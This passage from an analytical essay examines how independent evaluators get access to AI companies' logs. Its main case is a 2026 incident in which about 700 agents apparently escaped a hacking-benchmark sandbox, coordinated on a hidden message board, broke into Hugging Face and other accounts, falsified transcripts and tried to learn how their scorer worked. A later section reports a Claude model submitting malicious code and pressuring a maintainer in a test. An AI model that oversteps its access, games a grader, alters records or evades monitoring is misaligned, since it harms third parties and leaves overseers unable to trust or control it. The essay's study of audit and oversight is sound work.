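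OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced another alert to ExploitGym agents exchanging messages through Artifactory, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked Artifactory offline, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server, tightened access and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It now concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, so an operator's exclusive access to its logs does not guarantee that the right people there will read them.

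Once OpenAI investigated, it found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one cluster. The agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at other online services. Hugging Face's server logs would not have covered activity in those accounts.

### What the agents' transcripts added

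The outside team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, from the end of July to 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and on a copy of the message board the agents had set up in Artifactory.

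Hugging Face's summary had described the intruder as "the agent". The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and estimated that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together, the 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the highly persistent internal model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

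The investigators traced how the attack spread by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. Another agent found working credentials online the next day and posted them. Early on 11 July, that same agent discovered the malicious-dataset method, and a third agent reproduced it and shared the result. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects and joined in, and a few of them handed out assignments. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

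Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on the 13th. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs on the 12th, but they couldn't identify it.

The investigators also reached a different conclusion about motive. OpenAI, in its July announcement, and Hugging Face had both described an attempt to obtain the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how their answers would be scored. The agents could generate the flags themselves within hours of setting up the board, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them. They hoped that records of other models' runs, stored at Hugging Face, would help them get past that check.

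An agent with either motive might download benchmark data, so a list of downloads can't show which motive the agents had. Their written reasoning can help distinguish the two, and in this case their behaviour supports what they wrote, since an agent that only wanted the right answer could have submitted the flag it already had.

The transcripts were also the only record of actions the agents considered but didn't take. The investigators searched them for agents that had thought about warning a human and found between three and six, none of which had given a warning.

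| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | About 17,600 actions, from its own logs and the Modal sandbox | Also the escape from the test environment and the use of accounts elsewhere | The messages and reasoning behind the acts |
| Timing | 9 to 13 July | Earlier incidents from May, the intrusion itself, and attacks on OpenAI up to 19 July | Mainly 7 to 13 July, with approximate times for single actions |
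| Damage | Five customer datasets opened, credentials taken, internal clusters entered | 41 machines, four private code repositories, administrator-level access to a cluster | Outside the agreed scope |
| Operator | Unknown on 16 July | Itself, from 20 July, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Known from the start |
| Number of agents | A swarm of sandboxes | Many agents running on two models | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack |
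| Coordination | A shared base on the Modal sandbox | A message board with its own conventions | Who asked, who answered and who gave assignments |
| Motive | To steal the test solutions | The same, in its first announcement | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

Hugging Face could establish most of what happened on its own servers without OpenAI's help, but it needed OpenAI to confirm who was responsible and explain how the agents had escaped from the sandbox. On the day Hugging Face published its timeline, Willison (2026) noted that outsiders were still waiting for details of the escape. Information about the number of agents, how they divided the work and why they attacked came from OpenAI's internal records.

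But some of the coordination was visible from outside. The agents exchanged some files through Hugging Face datasets and sent commands to the machines they had compromised through a dataset that was public at the time. Someone who found those files could have seen that the intruder was passing instructions around, though probably not that hundreds of agents were debating what to do next.

### Tracing messages to test for missing transcripts

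Before relying on the transcripts, the investigators had to know how many were missing. As Zhao and colleagues' coverage result implies, the investigators couldn't work this out from the transcripts alone, but they could check them against the message board. If an agent had posted a message, its transcript should contain the action that posted it.

On their first visit, the investigators received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, they drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and succeeded for 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated that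 the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the attack activity.

OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had provided before. This time the set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that had produced each one.

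| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The published breakdown of the seven messages without an exact match lists eight, so one of the counts must be slightly off. In most of these cases, the agent's transcript ended too early or a sandbox reset had erased part of the record. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it.

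The sample supports these figures, with some room for error. With one failure in 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents is 4.7%, so "over 95%" is justified but "well over" depends on other evidence. For exact actions, seven failures give an upper bound of about 13%, so the true capture rate could be as low as 87%. As further evidence, the investigators used the length of the resets to calculate that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity had been lost in them.

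During the first two visits, they thought "PHASEONE", a name that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third, they learned from the more complete dataset that it was an agent, which had sent roughly a tenth of all the board's assignments while it was active. If they had published after the first visit, as originally planned, they would have had data on less than half of the attack.

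However, tracing could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for the board's name, and the investigators tested them with messages from that board. Such an agent would appear in neither the transcripts nor the messages, so the test results would still look excellent. The investigators did find agents communicating elsewhere, but judged this to be a small part of the total.

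Both records also came from OpenAI's systems, so the method protects mainly against accidental gaps and careless selection. An operator determined to hide an agent could remove both its transcript and its messages. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

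Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could have missed more careful falsifications. OpenAI had attested that it gave them unredacted transcripts, but even an honest operator can unknowingly hand over records that an agent has altered.

### The terms of the review

METR had set out what it wanted from such an investigation on 28 July. As The Decoder reported, it argued that investigators should establish which motives had driven an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, ideally with independent researchers in charge. The agreement that METR reached with OpenAI the next day was narrower. It covered seven questions:

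- which models took part, and what OpenAI used them for
- what instructions the agents had received
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

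OpenAI also set the dates the report covers, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those limits are sensible for a report about Hugging Face, but they exclude the message boards that agents built in May and the break-ins at OpenAI that continued until 19 July. The investigators were not allowed to check whether a model had gained administrator access before 26 June.

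In September, outside researchers published evidence of earlier message boards that agents had created on a public wiki and elsewhere on the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that these agents had been doing ordinary web searches, so agents can start communicating without a hacking benchmark or an impossible task. The wiki also appears to explain why agents on the Artifactory board began their messages with "zz". Wijk and colleagues, who had never been shown the earlier boards, had guessed that an agent copied the idea from the name of a software repository.

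Mowshowitz also accuses OpenAI of knowing about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face and keeping it out of the review. Part of the evidence is that visits from OpenAI's network addresses came just before the activity stopped. Such a record can show where a visit came from, but not what the visitor understood or whom they told. Still, outsiders had found a relevant episode in public records that the people with access to OpenAI's transcripts did not know about.

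Within the agreed scope, the investigators depended on OpenAI for every record. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. OpenAI supplied 20 exact times to test this method. The investigators also interviewed about nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming.

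The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They therefore couldn't test their explanations in the most direct way. For example, they thought impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, since the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. With the model, they could have given it solvable tasks and counted how often it still tried to cheat.

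#### Redactions

OpenAI could redact all non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It redacted some context on how the main model was trained and used, along with various quantities. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators' private report had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased others.

The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions "except where explicitly noted". This tells readers roughly where the gaps are, but only if they trust the investigators, because nobody else can see what was removed.

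#### Using the attackers' model to investigate the attack

The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports the investigators' warning that this arrangement could weaken their findings.

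The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages in total, more than the investigators could check. The team ran twelve searches of the full dataset for particular kinds of behaviour, but on the last visit it had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

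The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

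GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but doubted they would have detected any. It would have been useful to have another company's model check at least a sample of the analysis.

Commercial AI models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs were full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own machines. OpenAI's investigators had the same problem until OpenAI switched off the relevant safeguards for them.

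### The dispute over independence

Critics objected to these terms as soon as the report appeared. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, compared METR to a Boeing lobbyist wearing the badge of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. Ottenheimer argues that OpenAI provided the premises, datasets, credits and model used for analysis, could redact the result, and gave comments on its emphasis and tone that the investigators accepted. The public received the conclusions but no material for repeating the analysis.

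METR stated in its report that it had taken no payment apart from the credits, and it described the exercise as an excellent precedent. In a footnote, the investigators explained that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive findings.

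This candid admission supports the critics on the main point. Investigators who depend on being invited back have a reason to soften their wording, whatever their intentions. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, reliance on OpenAI's logs limits the review to 1 out of 3 overall, and it would arguably score 0 because the analysis used the same model as some of the attackers.

OpenAI nevertheless doesn't seem to have dictated the published findings. They contradict its first account of the motive, describe hundreds of its agents knowingly exceeding their instructions, and show that the transcripts it first selected held less than a third of the attack. The investigators had twice told OpenAI in drafts that the data might be incomplete, and OpenAI responded by supplying more. The terms probably harmed the choice of questions more than the answers, since OpenAI could keep the May message boards,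 its safeguards and its handling of earlier warnings out of the review without changing anything the investigators wrote.

An investigator with legal powers could have chosen those questions, but would still have needed similar transcripts and might have waited much longer for them. OpenAI's agents attacked in the second week of July, and METR and Redwood published on 26 August.

### Victims that notice nothing

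Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI could compare its own evidence with Hugging Face's public disclosure. Other victims may not notice an intrusion at all. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its agents had breached three organisations, two of which had reportedly noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

If that is right, discovery happened in the opposite order from the Hugging Face case. The two organisations may well have had server logs that recorded the agents' visits, but those logs would help only if someone had a reason to look at them. An outside evaluator who collected reports from victims would have missed both cases, as well as smaller breaches within the July incident. OpenAI found the four accounts at other services during its own review and promised to notify the services' owners.

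Counts of agent incidents depend heavily on operators' willingness to search their logs and report what they find. A company that discloses many incidents may have worse agents than its competitors, or it may search its logs more thoroughly. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, which suggests that the well-known cases are a small selection.

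### When the evaluator is the operator

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was running a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. According to the Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted.

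Because the Institute had run the agent itself, it didn't have to negotiate for the log. It could also rerun the scenario with one detail changed, which METR and Redwood couldn't do at OpenAI. The agent might have taken the maintainer for a fictional part of the test, so the Institute told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but the rate of attacks didn't fall.

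When the Institute separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Not knowing that the action was wrong therefore doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. Interviewing a model after an incident can also mislead investigators, since this model's answers were a poor guide to what it did in the scenario. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

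This arrangement has its own conflict of interest, because the Institute was investigating a failure in a test it had designed. The decision to leave internet access on was part of that failure. Anthropic's separate assessment gives some protection against a one-sided account, although Anthropic had a stake in how its model was judged.

Replays also become harder to interpret as models improve. When the Institute ran the scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may come from models recognising the scenario and behaving accordingly. Records of the newer models working on real tasks would help to separate the two, but the companies that run the models hold those records.

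## Audits under negotiated access to operators' logs

An evaluator can ask a company for access to records that only the company holds. If the company agrees, the two sides negotiate what the evaluator may read and publish. METR, two of whose staff investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has published a series of reviews under such agreements since October 2025. The reviews mostly concern AI developers that use agents in their own work and are therefore also the agents' operators.

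The terms of access varied considerably across three of METR's 2026 publications. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, draws on access to four companies' most capable internal models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, assesses a single document. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks working at the company.

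| Term | Frontier Risk Report, May | Review of Anthropic's report, October | Assessment inside Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company opened | Its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought; information on capabilities, internal use and monitoring | Its internal Risk Report and nothing else | About 15 staff interviews; data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use; the private Risk Report |
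| For how long | An assessment window of four weeks | No period stated; METR calls the review "relatively lightweight" | 12 August to 29 October |
| Who selected the evidence | METR chose its own tests; the companies supplied the rest | Anthropic, by writing the report | Anthropic shared the data, and METR's staff worked on site |
| Who paid | METR's donors; the companies supplied model access | METR's donors | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied free tokens |
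| Redaction and veto | The companies could redact or anonymise their information, or leave unannounced, but couldn't veto the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| What METR could say about redactions | It noted those it judged highly relevant | It stated that there were none | It could disclose them and say whether its findings depended on them |

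The entries on payment are based on METR's general funding policy. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Four companies and a silent exit

The *Frontier Risk Report* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment,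 but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the potential robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

OpenAI's July incident fits this forecast reasonably well, since about 700 agents pursued an unauthorised project for days. But the agents were working inside tests that OpenAI had started.

METR's access let it test the agents' means by giving the models difficult tasks, and look for signs of motive in their raw chains of thought. To assess opportunity, it relied more on what the companies told it about their monitoring. METR's summary of what each company supplied doesn't mention execution logs from agents at work, so the report is better evidence of what the agents could have done than of what they did.

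In a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee initiated, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents. METR reported finding several new vulnerabilities, and the *Frontier Risk Report* drew on the results. Such vulnerabilities matter to an outside evaluator even if nobody has exploited them, because they weaken a company's assurance that its monitors noticed nothing.

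The terms of the pilot also limit what readers can conclude from the published report. Any company could withdraw silently before it had approved the release of its non-public information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have seen the same four-company report. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms would have kept it from the public.

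Redactions raise a smaller version of the same problem. METR mentioned them only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that the companies removed interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it didn't flag these removals in the report. METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

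Even so, the pilot gave METR more editorial freedom than its earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

### Reviewing a company's own account

The October review is much closer to ordinary peer review than to an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's report on the risk of its models misbehaving in high-stakes settings and judged the argument. Reviewers in this position can spot a missing step or an overconfident conclusion, but if the report misdescribes what the company's agents did, they have nothing to compare it with.

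Anthropic had allowed more access to its material a year earlier. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it provided redacted and unredacted drafts, other documents, written answers and interviews. Evidently, a new engagement doesn't start from the best terms of the previous one.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after receiving its comments and didn't alter their conclusions. This is reassuring about the October review but less so about the arrangement as a whole, because the public would probably never have heard of a review that Anthropic had vetoed. An evaluator could reduce this problem by announcing each engagement at the start, so that readers would notice if no report appeared.

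A company that permits publication of a review may still receive an unfavourable verdict. In May, METR examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, even though Anthropic had supplied additional non-public material. METR (2026) also published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. This suggests that a document review can usefully lead a company to improve its argument, though the improved argument may still rest on incomplete records.

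### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not how a particular agent behaved. But of the three, it gave evaluators the deepest access and had the heaviest redactions, so it is a good test of what the public learns when evaluators can see a lot but publish much less.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

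The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

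Because the results are so sensitive to the method, the other evidence matters a great deal. But the assessment opens with a statement that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason was that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

That reason is plausible, since data on computing power and training methods would interest any competitor. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't judge how strongly the missing evidence supports the estimate. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might not have settled which was right, but it would have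 let other researchers argue for a different one.

The access was most clearly useful when METR compared the public and private versions of one Anthropic report. The public version, from August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

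The public statement was accurate, because the estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2. But readers of that statement alone couldn't have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR discovered this with relatively little access, since it needed the private report but not eleven weeks in Anthropic's offices or a search of the company's internal systems.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the assessment and used the same access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who wants to question either judgment has to work from METR's description of the evidence.

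### Anthropic's terms in autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic was following its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

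The consulting company Accenture was the first evaluator Anthropic named. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's team is to attack new models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

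On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. This access could greatly affect the selection of evidence. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could ask OpenAI for transcripts but couldn't search for them, whereas someone with an employee's tools can follow a lead without first explaining it to the company.

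Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication. Under the terms quoted in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of its model architectures. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

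These terms are better for readers than the ones in METR's three earlier publications, but they don't match METR's statement in November that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, not only information in certain categories. The work had started in August, two months before the announcement, so the older terms may still have applied. If so, the November redactions are little evidence of how Anthropic will use its narrower rights. The next assessment conducted entirely under the October terms will be a better test. The effect of the new terms will depend largely on how broadly Anthropic defines the categories, since a category such as "training information" could cover most of what an evaluator of a training process would want to publish.

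#### Who pays the embedded evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture, but not METR, for this work. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding and is paying directly because neither exists yet. Accenture also has the largest Claude Code deployment of any Anthropic customer.

Starting with Accenture is awkward by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture earns money from the evaluation and relies on the product. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but they work under professional standards and legal duties that embedded AI evaluators don't yet have.

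As a large customer, Accenture has the advantage of knowing how businesses use agents in practice, which a small research organisation might not know. It also operates agents itself, so some of its records would be useful to an evaluator of Claude Code.

### What other developers have offered

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both supported Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators in the leading companies, but by 19 October OpenAI had announced no plan to admit them, according to 凤凰网. The company has given outsiders access to some of its systems for particular projects. Besides the Hugging Face investigation, it let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its system for monitoring internal agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

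That exercise showed how well some of OpenAI's safeguards work, a question that METR's agreement for the Hugging Face investigation had excluded. But it tested the monitoring system as it stood in the autumn, so it can't show how well the system worked in July.

Google and Meta took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*, and METR tentatively plans to repeat the process in late 2026. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. These projects show that the companies are willing to cooperate, but they are not a standing promise of access that an evaluator could use after an unexpected incident.

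According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by commissioning anything from a review of one document to a team with employee-like access, so outsiders can tell little from the pledge alone about what the evaluators will see.

### Transcripts, checkpoints and 400 million tokens a minute

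Employee-like access does not specify which records an evaluator should read. On 14 October 2026, METR published a proposal for assessing a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Under the proposal, evaluators would have access to internal transcripts, including those from training, and could sample from checkpoints. They would also have enough capacity to process about 400 million input tokens a minute.

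Transcripts of internal work show what agents do on real tasks, including misbehaviour that no evaluator thought to test for. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Transcripts from this training may show whether the model earned its scores by cheating, and whether the developer trained it on tasks that resemble a safety test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them.

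Checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. An evaluator who can sample from them, meaning run them and collect their output, could use a series of checkpoints to find out when a behaviour first appeared, or replay an incident with one detail changed. The UK's AI Security Institute could run such replays with Claude Mythos 5, but METR and Redwood could not run them at OpenAI.

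The third request exists because people can't read this much text, so an evaluator would use AI models to read it. A rate of 400 million tokens a minute is 24 billion an hour. Evaluators need to read that much to find rare behaviour. For a 95% chance of finding something that occurs in a fraction p of transcripts, an evaluator needs about 3/p random transcripts, by the same arithmetic as for a clean series of tests.

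Suppose an average transcript contains 100,000 tokens. If an agent conceals something in one transcript out of 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 transcripts, or 3 billion tokens, and can process them in seven and a half minutes. If it does so in one out of a million, the evaluator needs 3 million transcripts, and one pass through them takes twelve and a half hours. Searching for several kinds of behaviour may take several passes.

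The calculation assumes that the AI reader recognises every example it sees. If it misses half of them, the evaluator needs twice as many transcripts. The reader could also share the faults of the model being assessed, particularly if the same developer built both. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. More tokens alone wouldn't correct that.

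Reading transcripts faster also would not reveal which ones are missing. METR and Redwood discovered a large gap in OpenAI's first selection because they could compare it with a message board. An evaluator with employee-like access could look for a similar second record, such as the developer's list of computing jobs, and check that every job has a transcript. An insider who controls both systems could still falsify the records, but the check should catch most ordinary mistakes.

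### Two scales for comparing access

Companies use phrases such as "deep access" and "employee-like access" for quite different arrangements. Two scales from January 2026 offer a more precise vocabulary.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels, a scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4 that describes how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Governments could, in principle, rely on an AAL-4 audit in an international agreement.

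METR's assessments so far belong towards the lower end, since each covered a limited period and depended on information from the company. Ongoing access would satisfy one requirement of the highest level but not the one about deception, because an employee's account only shows what is in systems the company controls. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for evidence leads to the same result, as it gives ordinary logs under the provider's control 1 out of 3 however freely the auditor can search them.

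Jacob Charnock and colleagues propose the other scale in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They wrote the paper partly because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They distinguish access to the model, information about the model and the time available, and define three Access Levels.

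| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

Charnock and colleagues believe that these levels correspond to different standards of appropriate access in the Code. They argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability, though it also creates security risks and requires more skill and staff. A developer and an evaluator could use the levels to define "appropriate" access for a particular test in their contract.

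The Access Levels only partly fit METR's work. The *Frontier Risk Report* arguably reached AL2, because the companies supplied raw chains of thought and a wide range of non-public information. The October review of Anthropic's report involved no model access, so it falls outside the scale. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for testing what a model can do, so they are also a poor guide to the access needed to audit an agent's conduct. An evaluator could have AL3 access to the model that sent the invented email of 4 March without having a log that shows the model sent it.

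The two scales therefore measure different things, and an evaluator could usefully report a position on both. Neither replaces a list of which records the evaluator requested, which it received and which it couldn't publish.

### What voluntary access gives and costs

Voluntary access can be quick. METR published its November assessment a week after its staff finished work at Anthropic, and the report on the Hugging Face attack came out within about six weeks of the attack's end. Cooperating employees can also provide evidence that the files alone would not. They can explain what an internal name means, point to a database the evaluator didn't know about, or admit that nobody trusts a particular measurement. A company compelled to open its records may have its lawyers answer such questions instead.

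These advantages depend on the company's continued goodwill. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be one because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

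The argument about authority is hard to answer. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome report. The argument about independence is fair but needs to be weighed against what METR has published. METR rejected the support Anthropic offered for a conclusion in February's report and criticised the wording of another in August's. It also has money from other sources, and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR depends on the companies mainly for access, and a reader commented under its summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* that METR needs the companies more than they need METR.

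Confidentiality limits who can do this work as well as what they can publish. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies have reason to insist on such measures. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May, they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses.

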